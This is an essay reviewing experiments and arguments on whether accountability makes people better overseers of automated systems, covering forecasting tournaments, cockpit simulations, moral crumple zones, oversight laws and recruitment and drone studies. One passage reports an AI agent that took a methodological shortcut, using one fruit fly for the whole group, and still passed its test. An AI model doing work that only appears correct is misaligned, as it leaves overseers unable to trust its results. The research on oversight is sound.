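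All participants first took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or combined accountability. People in the outcome group received accuracy scores as questions closed. People in the process group received a monthly score. Half of it was based on behaviour, such as how often they updated forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course. People in the combined group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

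Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a fifty-fifty guess on a question with two answers scores 0.5.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group had the best (lowest) score, 0.28, followed by the combined group with 0.30 and the process group with 0.33. These differences were statistically significant but not large. On questions with two answers, a forecaster would score 0.28 by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 63 per cent, and 0.33 by giving it about 59 per cent.

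The gap between individual forecasters was even smaller, at about 0.02, and it disappeared when Chang and colleagues used another measure of accuracy. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, a difference that a single-session experiment could easily have missed.

The result complicates the preference for process accountability, but it may not hold generally. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how events had turned out but got a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only after the season. The outcome group may therefore have improved because it had better feedback rather than because it expected to answer for results. More people also dropped out of the process group. Among those working alone, 78 per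 cent stayed to the end, compared with 86 per cent of the outcome group.

The process group also knew much of what its audience wanted, because the course had taught everyone the guidelines. Lerner and Tetlock recommend an audience whose views are unknown, so the tournament did not test the form of process accountability they consider most promising. Its conditions were closer to those in a company with a training manual. Across all three groups, people who reported more use of the guidelines made better forecasts, yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps some of its members mentioned the guidelines mainly to improve their scores.

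Process accountability did help people explain their predictions. When other forecasters read an explanation from the process group, they changed their own predictions 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the combined group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. About 85 per cent of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation. An overseer who has to explain her methods might therefore help her colleagues notice a machine's faults, even if her own decisions do not improve.

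Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. A separate group of unaccountable forecasters scored 0.41, much worse than the 0.28 of those accountable for outcomes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the three accountable groups because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably does not explain the difference, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, but the lack of feedback might.

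Overseers rarely have the advantages of these forecasters, who faced more than 130 questions and learned the answer to each. A recruiter never learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed. If outcome accountability works by letting people learn from their mistakes, it may do little to improve her judgement. It should be much more useful for someone who checks a machine's weather forecasts, because that person soon finds out who was right.

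Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best on tasks where standard procedures reliably lead to good results, but those are also the tasks that organisations can most easily give to an algorithm. The decisions left to people may tend to be those where a fixed procedure works less well.

### Selective use of algorithmic advice

Most experiments on automation and accountability test whether people rely on a machine too much. People can also rely on it selectively, following its advice when that advice fits what they already believe and doubting it when it doesn't. A recruiter who thinks older people struggle with new technology might accept a low ranking for a 58-year-old without question, then look for faults in the software when it ranks another 58-year-old first. She would overrule the software fairly often, so her employer might think she was supervising it well.

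In a survey experiment with Dutch participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people tended to follow algorithmic advice selectively when it matched their stereotypes. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they repeated the experiment to test whether pre-decisional accountability, which people learn of before they form a judgement, reduces this bias. They randomly assigned some participants to be accountable and others not.

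Their abstract describes the design but reports no results, so it is not evidence that accountability reduces selective use. Tetlock's theory gives reasons to expect either outcome. An accountable recruiter who cannot guess her reviewer's opinions should worry that he will notice if she treats two similar applicants differently. But even if she learns of the review before she decides on an applicant, she formed the stereotype behind her decision long before that, and she may just look for a more respectable reason to reject the applicant. If she thinks the reviewer shares her stereotype, she may not feel she needs another reason.

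### How well the conditions hold up

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues, summarises 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability has numerous desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, as well as negative ones. With so many experiments, the benefits are unlikely to be an artefact of one laboratory or task.

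The evidence is less certain for the full set of conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. An experiment can vary only a few features of accountability at once, so many studies may support the separate conditions without showing how they work together. For example, an employer may not be able to learn from them whether a reviewer's interest in process still helps when everyone knows what the reviewer thinks.

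The published record may also make accountability look more reliable than it is. The review's search log, Aleksovska's *Systematic Review Search Log and PRISMA Flow Diagram* (2019), lists published articles, books and conference papers as the sources. Experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish, so some will be missing. The studies in the log come from many settings, including negotiation, auditing, performance appraisal and shopping, and an effect on how a negotiator bargains may be weak evidence of how accountability affects someone monitoring an autopilot.

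Aleksovska and colleagues warn that the findings do not always transfer to public administration. An experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, offers some evidence that they can. Professional regulators and students made judgements from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to help the regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. Regulators often have to judge from incomplete evidence, so this task is closer to real oversight than one with a perfectly accurate gauge.

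The same project has also studied officials who answer to several audiences at once and have to decide whose demands come first. Many overseers are in this position. A recruiter may answer both to a manager who likes the software and to a regulator whose opinion she does not know. She sees the manager every day and may never hear from the regulator, so she could easily satisfy the manager and hope the regulator does not object.

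## The view that accountability cannot replace time, information and authority

Even a recruiter who wants to satisfy the regulator may be unable to. Suppose she has to decide on 40 applications an hour, and reading a file properly takes four minutes. She can read 15 files in that hour, so she has to accept the software's recommendation on the other 25. Expecting hard questions might make her choose the 15 more carefully or work through her break, but it cannot give her the extra 100 minutes she needs to read them all.

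Sceptics about accountability think that many overseers lack what they need to catch a machine's mistakes. An overseer needs time to look, information that does not come from the machine, the skill to interpret it and the power to act on it. Accountability gives people a reason to use these things but does not supply them. The sceptics say that if an organisation puts someone who lacks them in charge of a system, the main effect is to determine who is blamed when the system fails.

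A sceptic can accept that accountable students made fewer errors in simulated cockpits. Those students had gauges that were always right and usually had enough time to check them. The disagreement is about how many real overseers have these advantages.

### Why monitoring fails when tasks compete

In an influential 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it goes wrong.

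In a typical experiment on complacency, a person steers a simulated aircraft and manages its fuel by hand while a computer monitors the engine gauges. The computer occasionally misses a fault, and people overlook many of these failures. They catch nearly all of them when monitoring the gauges is their only task, so the faults cannot be hard to see. People shift their attention to steering because it goes visibly wrong as soon as they neglect it, while the gauges rarely seem to need checking.

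The problem then gets worse because the machine is usually right, so people who skip a check rarely suffer for it. A weekly review could interrupt this, but only if the reviewer asked about skipped checks that happened to do no harm.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, as well as teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but fell far short of eliminating the bias.

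Some people also look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in. The software's log would show that they had opened the right file, which would satisfy a manager who wanted proof that they had checked.

This account supports the sceptics only in part. Attention is limited, but people have some choice about where to direct it, and accountability could change that choice. A pilot who expects questions about the gauges may watch them more and steer a little less precisely, and her employer might be happy with that. But if the employer holds her equally accountable for both tasks, and she is already working as hard as she can, the extra pressure gives her no way to do better.

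### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, but this harms the operator and protects the technology's reputation.

Elish points out that many people share control of an automated system. Designers decide what the operator can see, managers decide which repairs can wait, and regulators decide which shortcuts to tolerate. Yet law and news coverage, she argues, still focus on one person in charge. A US regulation, for example, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though the autopilot may do most of the flying. If responsibility isn't shared along with control, the nearest operator will be held responsible for other people's decisions.

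One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Feeling more accountable would not have given the operators better information about the water level.

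Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, a fault that Airbus knew about and had begun to fix on other aircraft. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The wings then met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped warning of a stall while the aircraft was still stalled. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. Elish thinks the crew had enough information to recover, but two of the three pilots had flown mainly highly automated aircraft. They had about four minutes, and even the motive to save their own lives did not make up for the skill they lacked.

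Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, which the press attributed to a computer error. Elish points out that this harm came to light slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Also, the technicians could tell the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. Blame seems more likely to fall on operators who knew something was wrong and visibly did the wrong thing about it.

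Elish chose these cases to explain a concept, so they do not show how often it applies. Experiments on how observers divide blame between people and machines are better suited to measuring this. Her cases also concern blame after an accident, and blame can make overseers careful only if they expect it.

Both motive and capacity seem to have mattered in a later case, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Video showed the safety driver glancing down at her lap just before the impact, and the local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, a preliminary report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. More accountability might have kept the driver's eyes on the road. But her job was to watch for rare failures in a car that mostly drove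 itself, and people do this kind of monitoring badly.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Elish writes mainly about public perceptions, but governments have also made human oversight a legal requirement. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including bills, laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

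Green argues that human oversight policies exist so that governments can use risky algorithms, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. He also argues that people mostly cannot catch them. If both premises are true, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe without making them safer. They also shift accountability from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm towards frontline staff who had little say in it.

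The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Green cites a good deal of evidence for it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning, which many policies recommend, can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also acknowledges some contrary evidence. Staff who screened child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

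Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the program. Green argues that the program is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, judges need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and he doubts that they can.

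However, people who oversee algorithms badly may still be capable of doing better. Green reports that US judges often override a program's advice to release a defendant, and are often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges had the authority to disagree with the program and used it. One possible explanation is that judges may face angry headlines if they free someone who then commits a crime, but rarely do if they detain a harmless person. In that case, the judges were able to oversee the program well but answered to an audience that cared about only one kind of mistake. Green's objection to the policies still holds, because a law that relies on good oversight needs evidence of it, whatever the reason for the failures.

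### AI agents and public offices

Newer systems may make an overseer's job harder. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh did fieldwork for Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with several steps. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

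Even a conscientious overseer who checked only the answer would have approved it. The laboratory's staff found the mistake because they went through the agent's steps and knew how a biologist would have done the analysis. Going through the steps takes time even for simple tasks. Passi and Singh cite another study, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

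The fieldwork supports the claim that an agent's errors can go unnoticed when the result is good, and that finding them takes expertise. It is weaker evidence about people who must supervise an agent as it runs, because it comes from a single laboratory where staff were testing agents and examined the agents' work afterwards. Passi and Singh also warn that users will become moral crumple zones for decisions made by software builders and employers. They base this warning on argument and on earlier work such as Elish's, because none of the laboratory cases involved anyone taking the blame for an accident.

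Spatola (2026) makes a similar case about public administration in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article that draws on his own experiments rather than fieldwork in government offices. He reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. The finding appears to come from an experiment in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), in which chatbots gave people instructions, answers or both.

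Spatola argues that deadlines and productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept the machine's recommendations. An official whose manager counts closed cases looks less productive after stopping to question one. This is plausible, but the experiments do not show how often it happens in real agencies. They do suggest that relying on a machine can weaken people's ability to check it, which is awkward for supporters of accountability. If an office introduces strict reviews after two years of easy approvals, its staff may want to find errors but no longer be good at it.

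Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) warn in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. An expert who has to oversee a faulty system may therefore do worse than she would alone.

Overseers also need a motive to check, and that motive may weaken as machines improve. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people need stronger incentives to stay vigilant as AI makes fewer errors. If one output in ten is wrong, an overseer makes ten checks on average to find an error, so finding it must be worth more to her than the effort of ten checks. If one in a hundred is wrong, it must be worth more than the effort of a hundred. An organisation would therefore have to keep raising the rewards or penalties to get the same amount of checking.

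### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses several of the sceptics' concerns. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and mainly requires the companies that develop them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

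Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system runs and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

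These articles place the legal duties on organisations and do not make individual overseers answerable for missed errors, so they partly answer Green's complaint that oversight rules push accountability downwards. But Article 26 does not mention time. "Necessary support" could include a manageable number of cases, but an employer could also take it to mean only a training video and a telephone number. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions also give reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias will do much to prevent it.

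Employers do not have to comply with these duties yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

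### Holding the organisation to account

Supporters of accountability can reasonably reply that the sceptics have mostly shown that the wrong people are accountable. The manager who decided that the recruiter should handle forty applications an hour would have a reason to lower that number if he had to justify it to an auditor.

Green, a critic of human oversight, wants agencies to justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before they start using it. Passi and Singh, who are also critics, want deployers to say in advance who can halt an agent, and to give overseers dedicated time for the work. Both proposals would make people explain their choices to someone who can judge them, so they extend accountability rather than replace it. Green would also require the explanation before the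 agency has committed itself, which is when Lerner and Tetlock expect accountability to work best.

An accountable overseer also has reason to demand what she needs. A recruiter who knows that an auditor will question her might tell her manager in writing that she cannot check forty files an hour. The manager then has to lower the number or leave a record of his refusal, which makes it harder to blame her alone.

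This depends on her being able to complain safely. Elish suggests that the management climate at Three Mile Island, where managers regarded regulations as empty bureaucracy, may have kept worried operators quiet. The recruiter must also realise that she is missing errors, and she sees few signs of this when the software is usually right. If complaining seems risky, ticking every box on the review form is an easier way to protect herself. She may even stop feeling responsible for decisions in which she has so little choice.

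Managers can also treat accountability as paperwork, and an agency could meet Green's demand for a justification with a confident document that nobody tests. Requiring evidence makes this harder because the agency would have to show that its staff catch the algorithm's errors.

### Telling a lack of motive from a lack of capacity

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both accountability and time. Some overseers would have enough time to check each case and others would not, and half of each group would expect to justify their decisions. If people miss errors mainly because they lack motivation, accountability should help even those short of time, and extra time alone should help very little. If they mainly lack capacity, extra time should help whether or not they expect to justify their decisions. Accountability might also help only the people who have enough time,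 which both sides could accept. Researchers could run the same test varying access to independent information, or the authority to overrule the system, instead of time.

Shah and Bliss came fairly close to testing this view when they varied both accountability and the reliability of the aid. But a less reliable aid gives people more errors to catch without changing their time or authority.

Another approach would be to pay overseers generously for every error they catch and measure how many they catch under their normal working conditions. The recruiter with forty applications an hour can read 37.5 per cent of the files. If the software's errors are spread evenly across the files and the ranking offers no clue to where they are, she can catch at most 37.5 per cent of them. If she normally catches 10 per cent, better motivation could add at most 27.5 percentage points. She would need more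 time or better information to catch any of the remaining 62.5 per cent.

Researchers could also track where overseers look. An overseer who never looks at a faulty gauge may lack time or motive, but one who looks at it and still misses the fault probably needs something other than a reason to look. Researchers also need to measure how well overseers perform their other tasks. If accountable pilots notice more faults but steer worse, accountability has shifted their attention from steering to monitoring without increasing the total.

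Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only under certain conditions, particularly when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have an incentive to examine the output. This suggests that motive and capacity work together. An employer who relied on the finding would have to make checking easier as well as ask people about their checking.

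## Whether assigned accountability becomes felt accountability

An employer can assign accountability to an overseer by telling her that someone will ask about her checking. This can change how she works only if she comes to expect the questions, and an experiment with airline pilots suggests that she may not.

### Assigned and felt accountability among airline pilots

In the airline-cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots of aircraft with computerised instruments flew simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers varied how accountable the pilots were, and this had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation, and less likely to make errors, than pilots who did not report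 feeling this way.

To increase checking, an accountability instruction has to make people feel more accountable, and that feeling has to make them check. An instruction that does little to change the feeling will do little to change behaviour, even if the feeling strongly affects whether people check. Suppose that 80 per cent of pilots who feel accountable check a doubtful warning, compared with 50 per cent of those who don't, and that half of all pilots feel accountable without an instruction. If an instruction raises that half to 60 per cent, 68 per cent of the instructed pilots would check, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 pilots in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference.

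Airline pilots already answer to employers and regulators for how they fly, so perhaps the instruction could do little to make them feel more accountable. But some of the pilots did not report feeling accountable, so it could still have made a difference for them.

The link between feeling accountable and checking is weak evidence that the feeling caused the checking. The researchers found the link in a post hoc analysis, and enough comparisons will eventually produce a significant result by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because a 1996 NASA report by Mosier and colleagues describes the same pattern among students.

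Careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so finding the pattern twice does not show what produced it. In a hypothetical example, half of all pilots are careful, and of these, 80 per cent feel accountable and 90 per cent check. Of the rest, 20 per cent feel accountable and 50 per cent check. Even if feeling accountable had no effect on checking, 82 per cent of the pilots who felt accountable would check, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not.

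The pilots also reported their feelings after the flight, and their memories of it were unreliable. When they described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but the instruments had not shown. They could also have misremembered how accountable they had felt.

### A design that could settle the question

A better experiment would first have every pilot fly once without mentioning accountability, to show how carefully each one checks by habit. The researchers would then tell a randomly chosen half that an instructor will interview them about their decisions. All the pilots would know that the simulator records their flights, so the groups would differ only in whether they expected the interview.

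Before the next flight, half the pilots in each group would rate how strongly they expect to have to explain themselves, so their performance on that flight could not affect the rating. The other half would not be asked, because the question might itself make pilots expect an interview. The researchers would check whether the two halves flew differently, and would record which instruments the pilots looked at during the flight.

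If the ratings were the same in both groups, the announcement would not have made pilots feel more accountable, and the researchers would need something stronger, such as a real interview after the first flight. If the ratings rose but checking did not, felt accountability probably has little effect on checking. If both rose, the researchers could estimate the size of the effect. For example, if the announcement raised the average rating by 1.5 points and added six checks per flight, each point would add about four checks per flight. This calculation assumes that the announcement affects checking only by making pilots feel accountable. The estimate would be wrong if pilots also changed how often they checked because they took the announcement as a hint that the automation was faulty.

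### A legal duty and a promise of questions

Many overseers learn of their accountability from a written instruction, and *Check the box!* tested such an instruction. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers choosing five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the applicant's academic title. Participants could find these errors only by looking beyond the overview page.

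Besides the control group and the group warned about errors, a third group read a message that European data protection law required them to verify the software's assessment and that they were responsible for the selection. It ended with a notice that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

Kupfer and colleagues call this last group the responsibility group, but the promise of questions made its members accountable as well. The experiment is therefore a more direct test of accountability than its label suggests, and a more troubling one for those who expect accountability to make people vigilant. The averages for the three groups in *Check the box!* were:

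| Measure | Control | Warned about errors | Responsible, with questions to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
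| Own rating of decision quality (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The third group said more often that they had checked because they felt responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the control group. The rating is also hard to interpret, because participants rated a statement that mentioned responsibility under the EU's data protection law, and the control group's instructions had not mentioned that law. Someone in the control group could have felt very responsible and still disagreed with the statement. The statement also didn't cover whether participants expected to have to explain themselves.

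The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking, but not always where it would help. For the second job, the warned group spent longer on transcripts of applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality, but the software's errors were visible on other pages. None of the messages significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

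The promise of questions may still have had an effect. In the first task, the responsible group visited about two more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly four fewer to eight more. This range includes an effect as large as that of the error warning, which was about seven pages.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them whatever the instructions say, so the control group may have felt responsible too. This is plausible for students working in a university computer room. They also suggest that people improve when they have to answer for the process rather than the outcome. This explanation fits less well, because the message said participants would be asked about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability.

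The researchers also varied how the software presented its assessment. Half of each group saw one percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score spent less time on the overview page, averaging 106 seconds rather than 181 for the first job and 63 rather than 106 for the second. This difference may only reflect the time needed to read three ratings instead of one. People who saw different displays did not differ significantly in how much they checked the other pages or in how many suitable applicants they chose. The effects of the messages did not depend on which display people saw.

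### Leaving the overseer one option

The students in the recruitment task could choose any five applicants, but overseers of other systems have much less choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI system that restricts people's options affects their sense of responsibility.

Their 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In each video, a signal indicated a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, the AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was among those it left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

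Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another.

Faas and colleagues report test results without effect sizes, but readers can calculate them. Their Kruskal-Wallis test ranks everyone's ratings from lowest to highest and produces a number, H, that is larger when the groups' ranks differ more. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. For participants' ratings of their own responsibility, H was 98.87, so the share was 98.87 / 273, or about 36 per cent, which is a large effect. The share was 21 per cent for whether participants thought they had caused the crash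 or could have prevented it, and 7 per cent for whether they thought they could have foreseen it and understood it.

Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly. According to the abstract, the same was true of their ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the results section shows a significant difference between the groups (H = 11.35). That difference accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in those ratings, so people without a choice do not seem to have shifted much responsibility from themselves to the AI system or its developer.

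Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. An organisation could exploit this by giving overseers a choice between useless options. The overseers would then feel responsible for accidents they could not prevent, and could easily become what Elish calls moral crumple zones. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and doubt that offering them should satisfy the law.

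The experiment measured how responsible people felt for a bad outcome, which is different from expecting to explain a decision. It still has some relevance to accountability, because participants in all four groups answered three written questions about their reasoning after every decision. Despite giving these explanations, people with a single option felt less responsible than the others. That seems a fair judgement, since they could only approve the machine's choice or reject it and do nothing. They rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions.

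### Distance from the consequences

Cummings argues that a computer interface can weaken operators' sense of accountability even when they have real choices. She calls this a moral buffer, a psychological distance between people and the results of their actions. Her main example is a military operator who uses a screen resembling a video game to redirect a missile towards a target more than a thousand miles away. The operator knows that people may die but does not see it happen.

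Cummings cites Milgram's electric-shock experiments as evidence. She reports that 70 per cent of people refused to give the shocks when they could see the other person, but only 35 per cent refused when that person was out of sight and contact. She also thinks operators may treat an interface as a legitimate authority and come to feel that the machine is in charge.

Milgram's experiments are better evidence that screens weaken moral concern than that they weaken accountability, because the results concern distance from a victim and accountability depends on an audience. A missile operator may be a thousand miles from the target but sit next to a commanding officer and use a system that records every command. The operator could feel little for the people at the target and still expect to have to justify the launch.

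Cummings also describes how US Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and often incorrect. They may have felt that the machine was in charge, but they were also short of time, training and good information, and any of these alone could explain the error. Her article is an argument and does not test different interfaces. A test would give operators the same decisions and the same reviewer but different interfaces, and ask them, before they learned the outcome, how strongly they expected to have to explain their decisions.

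### Sharing the duty with a partner

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suspects that operators also treat the computer as a member of the group and leave part of their responsibility to it. If so, even someone working alone with an automated aid can blame the aid. She suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision.

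Skitka compared pairs of students with students working alone, which partly tests this suggestion. In the pairs, both students had to monitor, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Earlier research had found that people often perform familiar tasks better in company, but in one experiment groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

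The second person in each crew helped far less than an independent check would have. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 events out of six.

Social loafing is one possible reason. The co-pilots' arithmetic problems may also have distracted them, or both students may have relied on the same aid and relaxed at the same moments. Skitka did not report how responsible each partner felt, so we cannot tell these explanations apart. The experiment also does not support the advice to use fewer people, because students working alone made just as many errors. In a parallel NASA simulation, automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, but there were no solo pilots for comparison.

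Skitka's co-pilots could speak up, but they had no button to press and did not have to defend a decision of their own. Pairs might do better if each person had to make a decision, as under the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, where neither can assume that the other has checked.

### What leads an overseer to expect questions

Of the conditions these studies suggest, having a real choice has the best evidence. The drone experiment was fairly large, the researchers set how many options each participant had, and the effect was strong. But the ratings were of responsibility for a simulated crash, so applying the result to felt accountability is an inference. This inference is reasonable because a recruiter who can only click "approve" has little to explain.

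An overseer who makes a choice can be asked about it, but to feel accountable, the overseer must also believe that a reviewer will ask. Telling overseers that they will be questioned can be enough to change their behaviour, as it seems to have been in the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The airline pilots and the students in the recruitment task show that it may often not be enough. The students were told about the questions at the end of a paragraph about data protection law, and the researchers never asked any.

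In a real workplace, if a recruiter's annual training tells her that she is accountable but nobody ever asks her to explain a decision, she learns that she will not have to. None of these experiments tested whether people come to expect questions when they are asked repeatedly, or stop expecting them when nobody asks, although this is probably what employers most need to know.

Experiments may also understate how much a new review could increase felt accountability at work. Laboratory participants already suspect that someone is judging them, so announcing a review adds little to what they feel. A recruiter whom nobody has questioned for five years feels much less accountable to begin with. But she has also seen such announcements come to nothing during those years, and might need to see a colleague questioned before she believed this one.

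An organisation could check whether its overseers feel accountable by asking them, in confidence, who is likely to question them about last week's decisions and what that person would want to know. If most cannot name anyone, the policy has assigned accountability without making overseers feel accountable.

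## Whether accountability makes people hand more or less to the machine

A recruiter who expects questions about her choices can decide each case herself, so that she has reasons to give, or follow the software and cite its ranking if something goes wrong. People who think accountability makes overseers vigilant expect her to keep more decisions for herself. Some legal scholars expect the opposite, at least in court. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy quote the scholar Surden, who imagines a judge releasing a defendant despite a high computer-generated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored. Surden thinks the judge is safer adopting the recommendation, because she can always cite the score in her defence.

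Both predictions assume that people want to avoid criticism. They differ on which choice people find easier to defend, and that probably depends on who will question them.

### Sharing staff with an automated hospital

Wilkins's hospital game shows how accountable people act when they work beside a machine and can share staff with it. The player and a software agent each ran a hospital, and could send each other staff. One type of patient needed a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and the other needed a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. Each hospital earned a point for every patient it treated. Players could see exactly how many patients were in their own waiting room, but for the agent's they saw only a coloured square for each type of patient, from green for one or two patients to red for five or six.

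The students had two practice rounds of two minutes before the 16-minute game. Wilkins tested 41 of them and excluded one because the computer had failed to record the agent's score. He predicted that the 20 students who expected an interview would share more staff, and that both hospitals would treat more patients as a result. The averages were:

| Outcome | Expected an interview | Told that nothing was recorded | p-value |
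|---|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | 0.002 |
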